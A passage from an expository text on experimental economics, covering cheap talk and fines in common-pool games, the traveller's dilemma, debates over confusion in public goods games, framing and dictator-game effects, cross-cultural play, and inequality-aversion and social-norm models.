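According to the standard model, such cheap talk should change nothing. A promise to take less doesn't alter anyone's payoffs, and nobody enforces it. If the others keep their promises, selfish players earn more by breaking their own. They would therefore promise whatever made the others hold back, and the others, knowing this, would ignore them. In theory, talk can help players agree on one of several equilibria, because each then wants to do what they have announced. But this game had a limited number of rounds and only one equilibrium.

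Ostrom gives these results for the different rules:

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the largest gain | After paying fees and fines | Choices that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | – | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | – | 5% |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – | 13% |
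| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39% | Improvement wiped out | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% | 69% | – |
| Talk once and adopt their own fines | 25 | 93% | About 90% | 4% |
| Talk once, but adopt no such agreement | 25 | 56% | – | 42% |

Players used the conversations to work out the best total investment, divide it among themselves and promise to keep to their shares. When the total was higher than agreed, they scolded the unknown offender. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such remarks alone often got offenders to keep to the agreement again.

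Without conversation, fines were much less effective. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to impose fines of 10 to 80 cents, mostly on heavy users of the pool. But some who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. One conversation beforehand more than doubled the groups' gross gain. A likely reason is that players who have not agreed on a fair share have no shared idea of what deserves a fine, whereas in the public goods game a low contribution is easy to recognise.

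The groups that did best chose their own rules. Six groups of experienced players each held a meeting to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how many tokens each person should put in. The four groups that reached an agreement earned 93 percent, while the other two earned 56 percent and often broke their word. Because the groups chose for themselves, this comparison doesn't prove that the agreement caused the difference. Groups whose members already trusted one another may have been more likely to agree. Ostrom and colleagues also tested a single conversation without fines, which helped less than repeated ones. The two groups that reached no agreement offer a rough guide to the effect of such a conversation.

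Later work supports the view that talk works better than fines in such settings. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a public goods game in which, as in the common pool, the value of another contribution depends on how much the group has already given. Fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, with or without communication, while non-binding agreements worked well. In a 2010 experiment at Arizona State and Indiana universities, players moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens from a shared resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking produced a lasting increase in joint harvests, but costly fines on their own did not.

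The content of the talk also matters. *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Putterman and Page, 2002) compared meeting in person, typing in an anonymous chat room and announcing an intended contribution only as a number. The chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, so people did not need to see one another's faces. Announcing numbers had no overall effect. People limited to numbers could state an intention, but they could not explain why a plan was good for everyone, ask for a promise or shame whoever broke it.

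### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised another game in which people do much better than the equilibrium, at least under some payoffs. An airline has lost identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each separately to claim a value for their item. If the claims match, the airline pays both travellers that amount. Otherwise, the traveller who claimed less receives the lower claim plus a reward of *R*, and the other receives the lower claim minus *R*.

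Suppose claims can range from 180 to 300 cents and *R* is 5. If both travellers claim 300, both get 300. But a traveller who drops to 299 gets 299 + 5 = 304. The other would then do better with 298, and so on, until both claim 180. This is the only pair of claims at which neither traveller can gain by changing alone. The same reasoning holds when *R* is 180, so the equilibrium prediction is 180 in both cases.

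Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had students play both versions once, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). About 80 percent made the lowest claim when *R* was 180, as the theory predicts, but about 80 percent made the highest when *R* was 5. Practice does not remove the difference. Monica Capra and colleagues, in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), had people play ten rounds with claims between 80 and 200 cents. Claims fell towards 80 when *R* was large and stayed near 200 when it was small.

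The size of *R* determines how much a traveller can lose by misjudging the other. Someone who claims 300 against a claim of 180 gets 175 when *R* is 5 and nothing when *R* is 180. The equilibrium calculation doesn't account for this difference because it depends only on which choice is best given what the other player does, not on how much worse the alternatives are. Similarly, people cooperated less in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when they stood to lose more from meeting a defector. High claims also don't require generosity, since a traveller who wants only money does well to claim close to 300 if most other people do.

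### Are contributions just mistakes?

If people misunderstand a public goods game, their contributions may be a poor measure of their willingness to cooperate. A selfish player's best choice is to contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that, so any error looks like generosity. As these players learned the game, their contributions would fall, which would look like a collapse of cooperation.

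Early experiments suggested that confusion explained much of the cooperation. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995), Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Since one player could rise only if another fell, contributing could not benefit the group as a whole. Comparing these players' choices with those in the ordinary game, Andreoni attributed about half of cooperation to confusion and half to kindness. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) reached a similar figure by having people play with computers, which cannot benefit from contributions.

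Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West extended the objection to conditional cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), people filled in the strategy-method table for a game they knew they were playing with computers. They fell into the same types as before, including many who gave more when the computers gave more. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income also tended to cooperate more. Some people may feel an urge to be fair even to a computer, but the result makes it risky to treat giving more when others give more as evidence of fairness.

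To avoid that ambiguity, the experiments in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) hid the social side of the game. Players decided how many of 20 virtual coins to put into a "black box" that paid uncertain returns, without knowing that the box connected them to other players in a public goods game. They put in 40 to 50 percent at first and about 15 percent by round 16, much as players do in the ordinary game. The similar start is weak evidence, since someone choosing blindly between 0 and 20 would put in about half on average. The similar decline is stronger evidence, because these players could not have been disappointed in groupmates they didn't know they had.

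The speed of the decline also fits trial-and-error learning. Players have trouble seeing the effect of their own choice on the total if each coin returns 0.8 to its contributor or if the group is large. In black-box games of both kinds, players were still contributing about half after 16 rounds, and the average took 40 rounds to fall to around 6 coins. Burton-Chellew and West also cite a comparison of 237 published public goods games, in which contributions fell more slowly where players' earnings were less closely tied to their own giving. Their other evidence comes from games in which each token returns more than 1 to its contributor, so both selfish and generous players should give everything. In these games, many people hold some back at first, and contributions then rise with experience.

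In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested the two explanations for the decline directly. Most experiments show players both what their groupmates gave and what they earned, so a fall in contributions could be a response to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin put 616 people in Switzerland into groups of four for nine rounds of the standard game. After each round, players in some groups saw only contributions, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Players who know the rules can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so being told their earnings should make no difference to them.

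Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions, which adds up to a gap of about 14 points by the ninth round. Seeing what others gave had little or no effect on the decline. This is strong evidence that learning about payoffs drives much of the fall. People may still respond to one another, since earlier work by the same group found some matching of others' contributions when players could not see their groupmates' earnings. Showing people their earnings might also focus their attention on money without teaching them anything, but the results from the black box make this less likely to be the full explanation.

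Burton-Chellew (2022) re-examined the restart effect in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*. Contributions did not recover after a restart if players could not see what others gave. This suggests that some people contribute early in a game to encourage others to contribute, a selfish strategy that works only if the others notice. But contributions did recover when people knowingly played with computers, which cannot be encouraged, so confusion seems to cause some of the effect.

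Defenders of the usual interpretation replied that better instructions would solve the problem. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang and colleagues let people start only after they had correctly answered a quiz about the incentives. They then asked how much a person should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the rest of the group had given 30 units. Only 2.5 percent of people in one study and 4 percent in the other got this wrong, so Wang and colleagues concluded that confusion was not an important cause of cooperation.

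Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another result in the same data. Wang and colleagues had also asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74 percent of the people in the second study got this wrong, even after passing the quiz. The two questions test slightly different things, because a person can know that zero is best when the others give 30 without seeing that it is best whatever they give. Somebody who thinks their own choice will influence the others in the same round may get only the easier question right.

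Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between failing the harder question and a person's type, but Strømland and colleagues note that 72 people are too few to detect one reliably. They cite a study of 2,042 people by Toke Fosgaard and others, in which about 40 percent passed a quiz but failed a question similar to the easier one. Confusion in that study substantially affected how many people appeared to be of each type. The 74 percent figure may overstate the problem, since the harder question is abstract and a person could misread it and still choose sensibly. Even so, people can evidently pass a quiz without understanding the game.

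The objection therefore succeeds against a common use of these experiments, which is to measure altruism. A first-round contribution of 50 percent does not measure how much people care about strangers, and the later decline is not good evidence that altruists were disappointed. The finding that doubling the return left one-shot contributions unchanged also supports the objection, because people who gave out of concern for others would have had more reason to give at the higher return. A habit of giving about half, whatever the payoffs, could also produce that result.

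Confusion is a much weaker explanation for what happens when people talk. Conversation probably helped the common-pool players understand their situation, but a selfish player who understands it better should take more from the pool as soon as the others hold back. With the group at its best total of 36 tokens, a player who added one more would have earned nearly 8 cents extra, with no risk of being identified. In the groups with 10 tokens each, players kept to the agreement in 349 of 368 decisions. Some may have done so selfishly, to keep the others cooperating until near the end. But that strategy depends on each player believing the rest will keep their word, and groups with the same payoffs did not manage to cooperate this way before they talked.

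Punishment is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding. A player may not realize that contributing 20 tokens means losing 12, but experimenters state plainly in the instructions that punishing somebody costs money. When students paid to fine a person they would never meet again, most chose someone who had given less than the average. That choice requires an idea of what a groupmate ought to have given, which is not part of the payoffs.

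## The same payoffs in different settings

If people come to an experiment with ideas about how they and others ought to act, changing the setting should change their behaviour even when every payoff stays the same. Researchers have tested this by renaming a game, adding options that generous people should have no reason to use, and running the same game in villages and cities around the world. Behaviour often changes, though the best-known effect is larger than most found since.

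### One game with two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had 48 male Stanford students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma. The game was called the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the other half, with the same rules and payoffs. In the first round, about one third of the Wall Street group and about two thirds of the Community group cooperated. Dormitory advisers who knew the students had predicted who was likely to cooperate, but the students they expected to cooperate behaved like those they expected to defect.

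The same thing happened with 40 Israeli trainee pilots, who played the game in Hebrew as either the "Bursa Game" (after the stock exchange) or the "Kommuna Game". Their flying instructors could not predict who would cooperate either. When the researchers drew raters' attention to the name, the raters expected it to shift cooperation by only 15 to 20 percentage points, about half the actual difference.

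These were small samples, and a selfish player may cooperate early in a seven-round game to encourage the partner. Later experiments have mostly used games that people play once. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, collected the results, including these comparisons between a communal name and a commercial or tax-related one:

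| Names compared | Game | People | Difference in cooperation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community, Stock Market | Prisoner's dilemma, once | 448 | +18.5 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Prisoner's dilemma, once | 204 | +10.7 |
| Community, Banker | Prisoner's dilemma, once | 52 | −8.9 |
| Teamwork, Paying Taxes | Public goods game, once | 528 | +8.7 |
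| Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods game, once | 93 | −0.5 |

The name of a game can evidently affect cooperation in a two-person dilemma, but probably by less than 35 points, and the evidence for larger groups is weak. Mollerstrom, who worked on the experiment with 448 people, points to a study by Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt in which the word "community" did not increase cooperation, apparently because the participants had a low opinion of their own community.

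A game without a name still has a context for its players. Goerg (2020) cites an experiment by Engel and Rand in which people given an unnamed prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often as people given a cooperative description, and more often than people given a competitive one. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that players' own associations with an unnamed game can influence them much as a name does.

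Bernold and colleagues also ran their own test with 188 people in Zurich. In a public goods game played once, people contributed 50 to 60 percent of their tokens whatever the game was called. When they played ten rounds with changing groupmates, first-round contributions were similar, but the average over all ten rounds was 11.2 tokens out of 20 in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. People who had shown more concern for others in an earlier task kept contributing in the Community Game, while similar people in the Wall Street Game cut back sharply. But each name had only two sessions of about 24 people, who influenced one another as they played, so a few early choices could have produced much of the gap.

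### Expectations, rules and meanings

A game's name could affect cooperation by changing what people expect their partner to do. It could also change which rule they think applies, such as "do your share" or "get the best deal you can". Or it might change what an act means, so that defecting seems like a betrayal in a community but ordinary business on a stock exchange.

In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. Swedish students played a prisoner's dilemma once for real money. Each earned 50 kronor if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the partner 5. In the ordinary version of the game, 26 percent cooperated when it was called the Stock Market Game and 45 percent when it was called the Community Game.

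In another version, a computer chose for the partner, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as people had in the ordinary version with the same name. 27 percent of players cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 29 percent in the Community Game. If players had followed a rule like "cooperate in a community" regardless of who their partner was, the name would have affected their choices here too.

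Perhaps players in the Community Game wanted to look generous, and had no reason to act on this if their partner would never learn what they had done. To test this, Ellingsen and colleagues repeated the passive-partner version with partners who knew the game and saw the player's choice. The name still made no significant difference. This is evidence that players weren't trying to look generous, although people might care more about how they look to a partner who is also making a choice.

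In the last experiment, one player moved before the other. The second player stated how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they did not have to guess the first player's move. The game's name had no significant effect on first or second players. If the word "community" made people keener to return a favour, second players should have returned cooperation more often in the Community Game.

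The results fit the idea that names mainly change expectations. Expectations can only matter if people care about more than money, because a selfish player defects whatever the partner does. Suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner bothers someone as much as losing 60 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 80 − 60 = 20, compared with 50 for cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is worth 20 and cooperating 5. This person does best to match the partner, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria when two such people meet. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when

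50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 20, or *p* > 1/3.

If the word "community" raises someone's estimate of *p* from a quarter to a half, that person switches from defecting to cooperating, even though their preferences haven't changed. A second player who already knows the first player's move doesn't need the word to predict it.

The computer cooperated as often as real partners had, so players who cared only about the probability of cooperation should have treated the two alike, but players didn't. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that people want to be kind to a partner who is willing to cooperate, and a partner whose choice comes from a computer has shown no such willingness. Players also knew how the computer chose but not how often it would cooperate, so they may have guessed different rates of cooperation for the two.

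The comparison between simultaneous and sequential play is also indirect. Ellingsen and colleagues ran the sequential game in 2009, after the financial crisis, with a different group of students. Mollerstrom acknowledges that public criticism of bankers could have changed how students reacted to the words "stock market". A single experiment that randomly assigned people to either order of play would be more convincing.

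Other evidence supports the role of expectations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that players in a repeated game with leaders and followers contributed more under "Wall Street" than under "Community", the reverse of the usual pattern. The difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for what players expected of one another and what they thought others expected of them. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz found that describing a choice as giving or taking changed both behaviour and expectations in a prisoner's dilemma. The description had no effect in a dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no choice to make.

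### Giving when taking is possible

That simpler division task is called a dictator game. The recipient can do nothing, so the dictator doesn't need to guess how anyone will act. Experimenters have often used the game to measure generosity, and usually more than 60 percent of dictators give something. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, showed how much giving depends on the available options.

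In an experiment with University of Maryland students, List gave each dictator 10 dollars and each recipient 5 dollars. In the standard version, a dictator could give away up to 5 dollars. Other dictators could also take money from the recipient.

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
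| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Same options, but both people had worked for their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Someone who gives away a dollar they could have kept appears to want a slightly more equal division. If they cared only about the final division, a chance to make it less equal should not tempt them. Yet when dictators could also take money, the share who gave fell from 71 to 10 percent. The standard version had only 24 dictators, but a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance.

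How much dictators took depended on where the money came from. When they could take up to $5 that nobody had earned, at least half took $4.50 or more. When List had both people earn their money by sorting mail for half an hour, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took. The payoffs and options were the same in both versions, so people seem to have applied a different rule to money that somebody had worked for.

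List offers two explanations for the effect of the taking option. The first is that an experimenter who hands someone money and asks how much they would like to share seems to expect a gift, so keeping everything breaks an implied rule. The option to take suggests a different rule, under which giving nothing is acceptable. The second is that giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the standard game but shows restraint when taking is allowed. List's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

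Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, tested whether people care how an act appears, apart from its payoffs. Dictators with 10 dollars to divide could instead leave with 9 dollars, and the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. About a third of them left. They could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars, or kept 9 and given the recipient 1, so no concern for the final division can explain their choice. When recipients would never find out about the game anyway, only one person gave up a dollar to leave. Many dictators who give may therefore be trying not to disappoint someone who knows they had the choice.

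Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) also provide some direct evidence about rules in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation*. They compared two forms of a four-person public goods game, with 3,653 people in all. In one, each person had 10 tokens and could give any of them to the group. In the other, the group already held 40 tokens and each person could withdraw up to 10. Giving 4 tokens in the first has the same effect on everyone's earnings as withdrawing only 6 in the second.

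Without time limits, people who could give tokens gave an average of 6.6, while those who could withdraw them left 6.1. People thought that others would judge free-riding less harshly when it meant withdrawing tokens than when it meant giving none. But the gap in cooperation is small, and expectations differed too. People who could withdraw tokens were also better at working out how to maximise their own earnings, and in one exploratory analysis the gap disappeared after accounting for differences in understanding. The experiment shows that judgments of what is acceptable can change while payoffs don't, but not that those judgments caused the change in behaviour.

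Changing only the name of a dictator game has had little effect. Mollerstrom mentions follow-up work that found none, which supports the view that names matter mainly by changing what players expect a partner to choose. But some other changes of wording do matter. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes an experiment by Chang and others in which presenting the transfer as a tax changed how much American participants gave, depending on their political identity. Bergh and Wichardt (2022), in *Mine or ours*, found that small differences in the instructions change how people see a dictator game. The results may be inconsistent partly because, as Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017) point out in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, most studies have used brief cues that don't clearly imply any particular offer.

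### The same games in small-scale societies

People from different societies play the same game very differently, even when it has no special name. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reported experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main experiment was the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it division from Weibull's example, in which purely selfish players would settle on a tiny offer.

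In industrial societies, proposers offer around 44 percent on average. Across the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, even though most were below 30 percent. They came closest to the selfish prediction, but no society matched it fully.

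Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. Differences between individuals in the same society, such as wealth or sex, explained little. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes how markets might raise offers. People who often trade with strangers need rules for treating them fairly, and may follow those rules even when nobody is watching. The reverse is also possible, since markets may spread more easily where such rules already exist.

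A second project, which brought the total to 24 societies, also found the link with markets. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* notes that people with little involvement in markets tend to give less in economic games. Rustagi and others found a similar relationship in 57 Ethiopian communities whose members are tied to their land, so it is unlikely to arise only because fair-minded people move to market towns. In the later work, people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers, as the Centre for Human Progress notes in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026).

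Among rich market economies, the differences can be small. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports a trust game played by 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. One person could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient could return some. People sent 60 percent of their money on average, with relatively little difference between countries.

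Players in some of the small-scale societies seem to have recognised a local institution in the game. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, called a public goods game the "harambee game", after the collections that households make towards something like a school or road. They contributed 58 percent of their money on average.

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers sometimes offered more than half, and responders often refused. Someone who wants money, or even an equal share, has little reason to turn down 60 percent. In these societies, though, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later and puts the recipient in a subordinate position. The games were anonymous, so no such debt could arise, but players apparently still treated the offer as that kind of gift.

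Researchers who knew the societies well offered these explanations, but only after seeing the results, and another institution might have seemed to explain a different result equally well. Lee Cronk (2007) ran a stronger test in *The Influence of Cultural Framing on Play in the Trust Game*. Maasai men in Kenya played a trust game, which Cronk described to some of them as an *osotua* game. *Osotua* is a relationship in which partners help each other in times of need and ask for no more than they require. The men who heard this description sent less, returned less and expected less back. The name reduced transfers even though it is associated with close mutual obligation, because the obligation is to meet a need and no one in the game was in need.

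Such cases make it hard to use the games as a common scale of generosity. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* argues against treating them as "social thermometers" for comparing cultures. If an Au player refuses an offer of 60 percent to avoid a debt and an American student refuses an offer of 20 percent because it is insulting, refusal rates in the two groups don't measure the same thing.

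### Punishing people who contribute

Whom people punish also differs between societies. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the four-player public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment with strangers, a player could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from a groupmate.

Students everywhere fined free-riders. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also often fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne. With fines available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. The opportunity to punish had greatly raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiments in Zurich, but it did not have the same effect everywhere.

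Revenge is one likely reason. A free-rider who suspects a generous groupmate of fining them may retaliate, as some of Ostrom's players did in the common-pool game. Others may also feel that a very generous player makes them look bad. Fines on contributors were more common where the rule of law was weaker and people disapproved less of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A correlation across only 16 cities can't show which of these conditions matters, but it fits Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can support almost any behaviour.

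Wording can also affect punishment within one society. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people cooperated and punished more when the options had moral names, although the monetary payoffs were the same.

### How much of the standard theory survives

A defender of game theory can accept all these results. As List points out and Weibull argued, they count against the combination of equilibrium play and selfish preferences, not against either assumption alone. If people want to match a cooperative partner, they are playing a game with two equilibria. The game's name can help them settle on one, just as a landmark that two travellers both notice can help them meet in Schelling's example.

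If a game's name affects cooperation by changing what players expect of each other, it should stop mattering once the second player can see what the first has done. Ellingsen and colleagues found this result. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, the name should still have affected the second player's choice. On the expectations view, preferences can stay fairly stable while expectations vary with the setting.

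The defence is weaker for the dictator games. List's dictators had no partner's choice to predict, yet they behaved differently when they could also take money from the other player. Concern for how the money is divided, however generous, is not enough to explain the change. A theorist can still describe the behaviour as rational by adding a desire to follow a rule or to avoid looking selfish, but that desire has to depend on the available options and on who will know about the choice.

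Equilibrium reasoning also doesn't predict how a name will change people's behavior. *Another frame, another game?* (2016) notes that researchers have documented these effects well but lack a coherent explanation. "Community" raised cooperation in Stockholm and lowered it in the leadership experiment, while *osotua* made the Maasai send less. A theorist could find an equilibrium that fits each result, but to predict it, they would have needed to know what the word meant to the players.

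## Models that put fairness and norms into the choice

Most economists have responded to these failures by keeping the methods of game theory and changing the assumptions about players. Some models add fairness or a norm to what each player wants. Others change the question players ask themselves, or let players make mistakes. All of them can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma used so far, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0.

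### A dislike of unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more, though usually not as much. If player *i* earns *xᵢ* and the partner earns *xⱼ*, player *i*'s utility is

*xᵢ* − α · max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β · max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0).

Here α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead. Both are zero for a selfish person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and is always below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

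A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and is 3 ahead, which is worth 3 − 3β. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is at least as good once β reaches 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −3α and defecting is worth 1, so defecting remains best for everyone. If both players have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, the utilities are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −3, 1.2 |
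| **Row defects** | 1.2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. Cooperating is still risky, because these players suffer badly if they are exploited. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating is better only when 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 1.2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/6.

The same preferences explain why one selfish player can ruin a public goods game. Suppose three of the four players contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. A contributor who holds back one token gains 0.6 in money and narrows the gap with the free-rider by 1, but gets 1 ahead of each of the other two contributors. Fehr and Schmidt average these comparisons over the three other players, so the contributor's utility changes by

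0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3.

This quantity is positive for every allowed α and β, so even very fair-minded contributors hold back. In the surveyed experiments, 73 percent of people contributed nothing in the final round.

Fines can reverse this result. If players can pay 1 token to take 5 from someone else, one player with an α above 1.5 and a β of at least 0.6 can be enough to sustain full contributions. Before any fines, a lone free-rider would have 44 tokens and each contributor 24. The fair-minded player would pay 5 tokens to take 25, leaving both with 19, whereas the free-rider would have had 32 by contributing. Dislike of inequality doesn't explain why players in Muscat and Athens fined people who had given at least as much as they had. Those players already had at least as many tokens as the people they fined, so a fine could only put them ahead or further ahead.

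To get numbers for α and β, Fehr and Schmidt used ultimatum games. In their model, a responder accepts a share of at least α/(1 + 2α), so rejections reveal α. They suggested that 30 percent of people are selfish, 30 percent have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, 30 percent have 1 and 0.6, and 10 percent have 4 and 0.6. Applying these figures to the Californian prisoner's dilemmas, where mutual cooperation paid *x* dollars, gives the following cooperation rates:

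| *x* | Observed | Predicted if people judge their partners correctly | Predicted if everyone is sure their partner will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 0% | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% | 70% |

The first prediction fails completely. Fehr and Schmidt do not expect people to play an equilibrium the first time, so the Californians may have been too optimistic about their partners. But even complete optimism cannot explain the results when *x* was 3 or 5.

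The model also does not account well for the effect of labels, because renaming a game changes neither the earnings nor the two weights. A name could still move players from one equilibrium to the other, but the formula cannot be used to predict which name will do this. The model also does not explain why List's dictators gave less often when they could also take money.

The formula also treats an unfair act and an unlucky outcome alike. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) cite ultimatum experiments in which people rejected low offers less often when they knew a computer had generated them. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter but left them out to keep the model simple enough for large groups.

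### Norms that depend on expectations

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people's preference for following a norm depends on what they expect of others. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, explain that a social norm exists when people know that a rule applies to their situation and prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it. Someone who personally approves of a rule may therefore stop following it when others stop.

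When these conditions hold, a player's utility is

own earnings − *k* × the largest loss that breaking the norm causes to anyone other than the person who broke it,

where *k* is the player's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose the norm is to cooperate with those who cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator costs the partner 2, so it is worth 3 − 2*k* to the defector. Cooperating is better once *k* is above 1/2. If both players defect, neither has broken the norm, and each gets 1. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* gives a similar example to show how a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria. The penalty also applies to the victim, because Bicchieri assumes that people dislike suffering a breach as well as committing one. A player with a *k* of 1 should therefore cooperate only if the partner is more than 75 percent likely to do so.

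This resembles the result for unequal earnings, but here the setting determines what counts as a breach. Bicchieri argues that people often compare a new situation with ones they remember and follow the usual rule without much thought. If the name "Community Game" reminds players of occasions when people share, it could activate a norm of cooperation. The theory also fits the finding that the name made no difference when a computer chose for the partner, since such a partner cannot follow a norm. It fits less well with the finding that second players ignored the name, because the name could still have changed what they thought they ought to do.

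Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe experiments that measured these expectations separately from behaviour. In one ultimatum game, Bicchieri and Chavez let proposers split 10 dollars equally, keep 8 and offer 2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know they had used it. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether the proposer had used it, proposers most often chose to keep 8. The payoffs were the same, so many proposers seem to have cared more about appearing to follow the norm than about following it.

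Expectations about what people do can also outweigh expectations about what they approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao told some dictators that most earlier participants had been selfish but that most thought dictators should be generous, and told others the reverse. In both cases, only the information about behaviour affected what dictators gave.

The theory is harder to apply when several norms could be relevant, and people may choose the one that pays them more. In a trust game described in the same survey, the investor began with twice as much money as the trustee. Returning some of the investment would have repaid a favour but increased inequality, and most trustees returned nothing. When both began with the same amount, returning money would both repay the favour and reduce inequality, and most trustees returned some.

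### Rating choices and words

To use a norm to predict behaviour, researchers need to know what the norm is before they see what people do. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a method for finding out. They described versions of the dictator game to one group of people, who rated how socially appropriate each choice was. Raters earned money for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say. Krupka and Weber then modelled the choices of other people, the dictators, as

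utility = value of the money + γ × appropriateness rating,

where γ is how much a person cares about acting appropriately. The ratings helped predict how giving would change between versions of the game, including versions with the same possible final divisions. The weights on money and appropriateness were also fairly stable across experiments, which allowed predictions from one experiment to another.

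In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose raters score cooperating at +1 and defecting at −1. Defecting earns 1 more but loses 2γ, so a player with a γ above 1/2 cooperates whatever the partner does. Most people don't cooperate so unconditionally, and the model can predict that they will match their partners only if raters judge defection less harshly when the partner also defects.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation*, used a similar utility function to explain conditional cooperation in a public goods game. They assumed that the norm was to give as much as the others' average, then estimated how much each person respected it from the amounts that person gave. Most people appeared to respect it strongly. But this procedure would also count people as following the norm if they matched computers' contributions out of confusion.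 Ratings collected separately from the contributions would make that mistake easier to detect.

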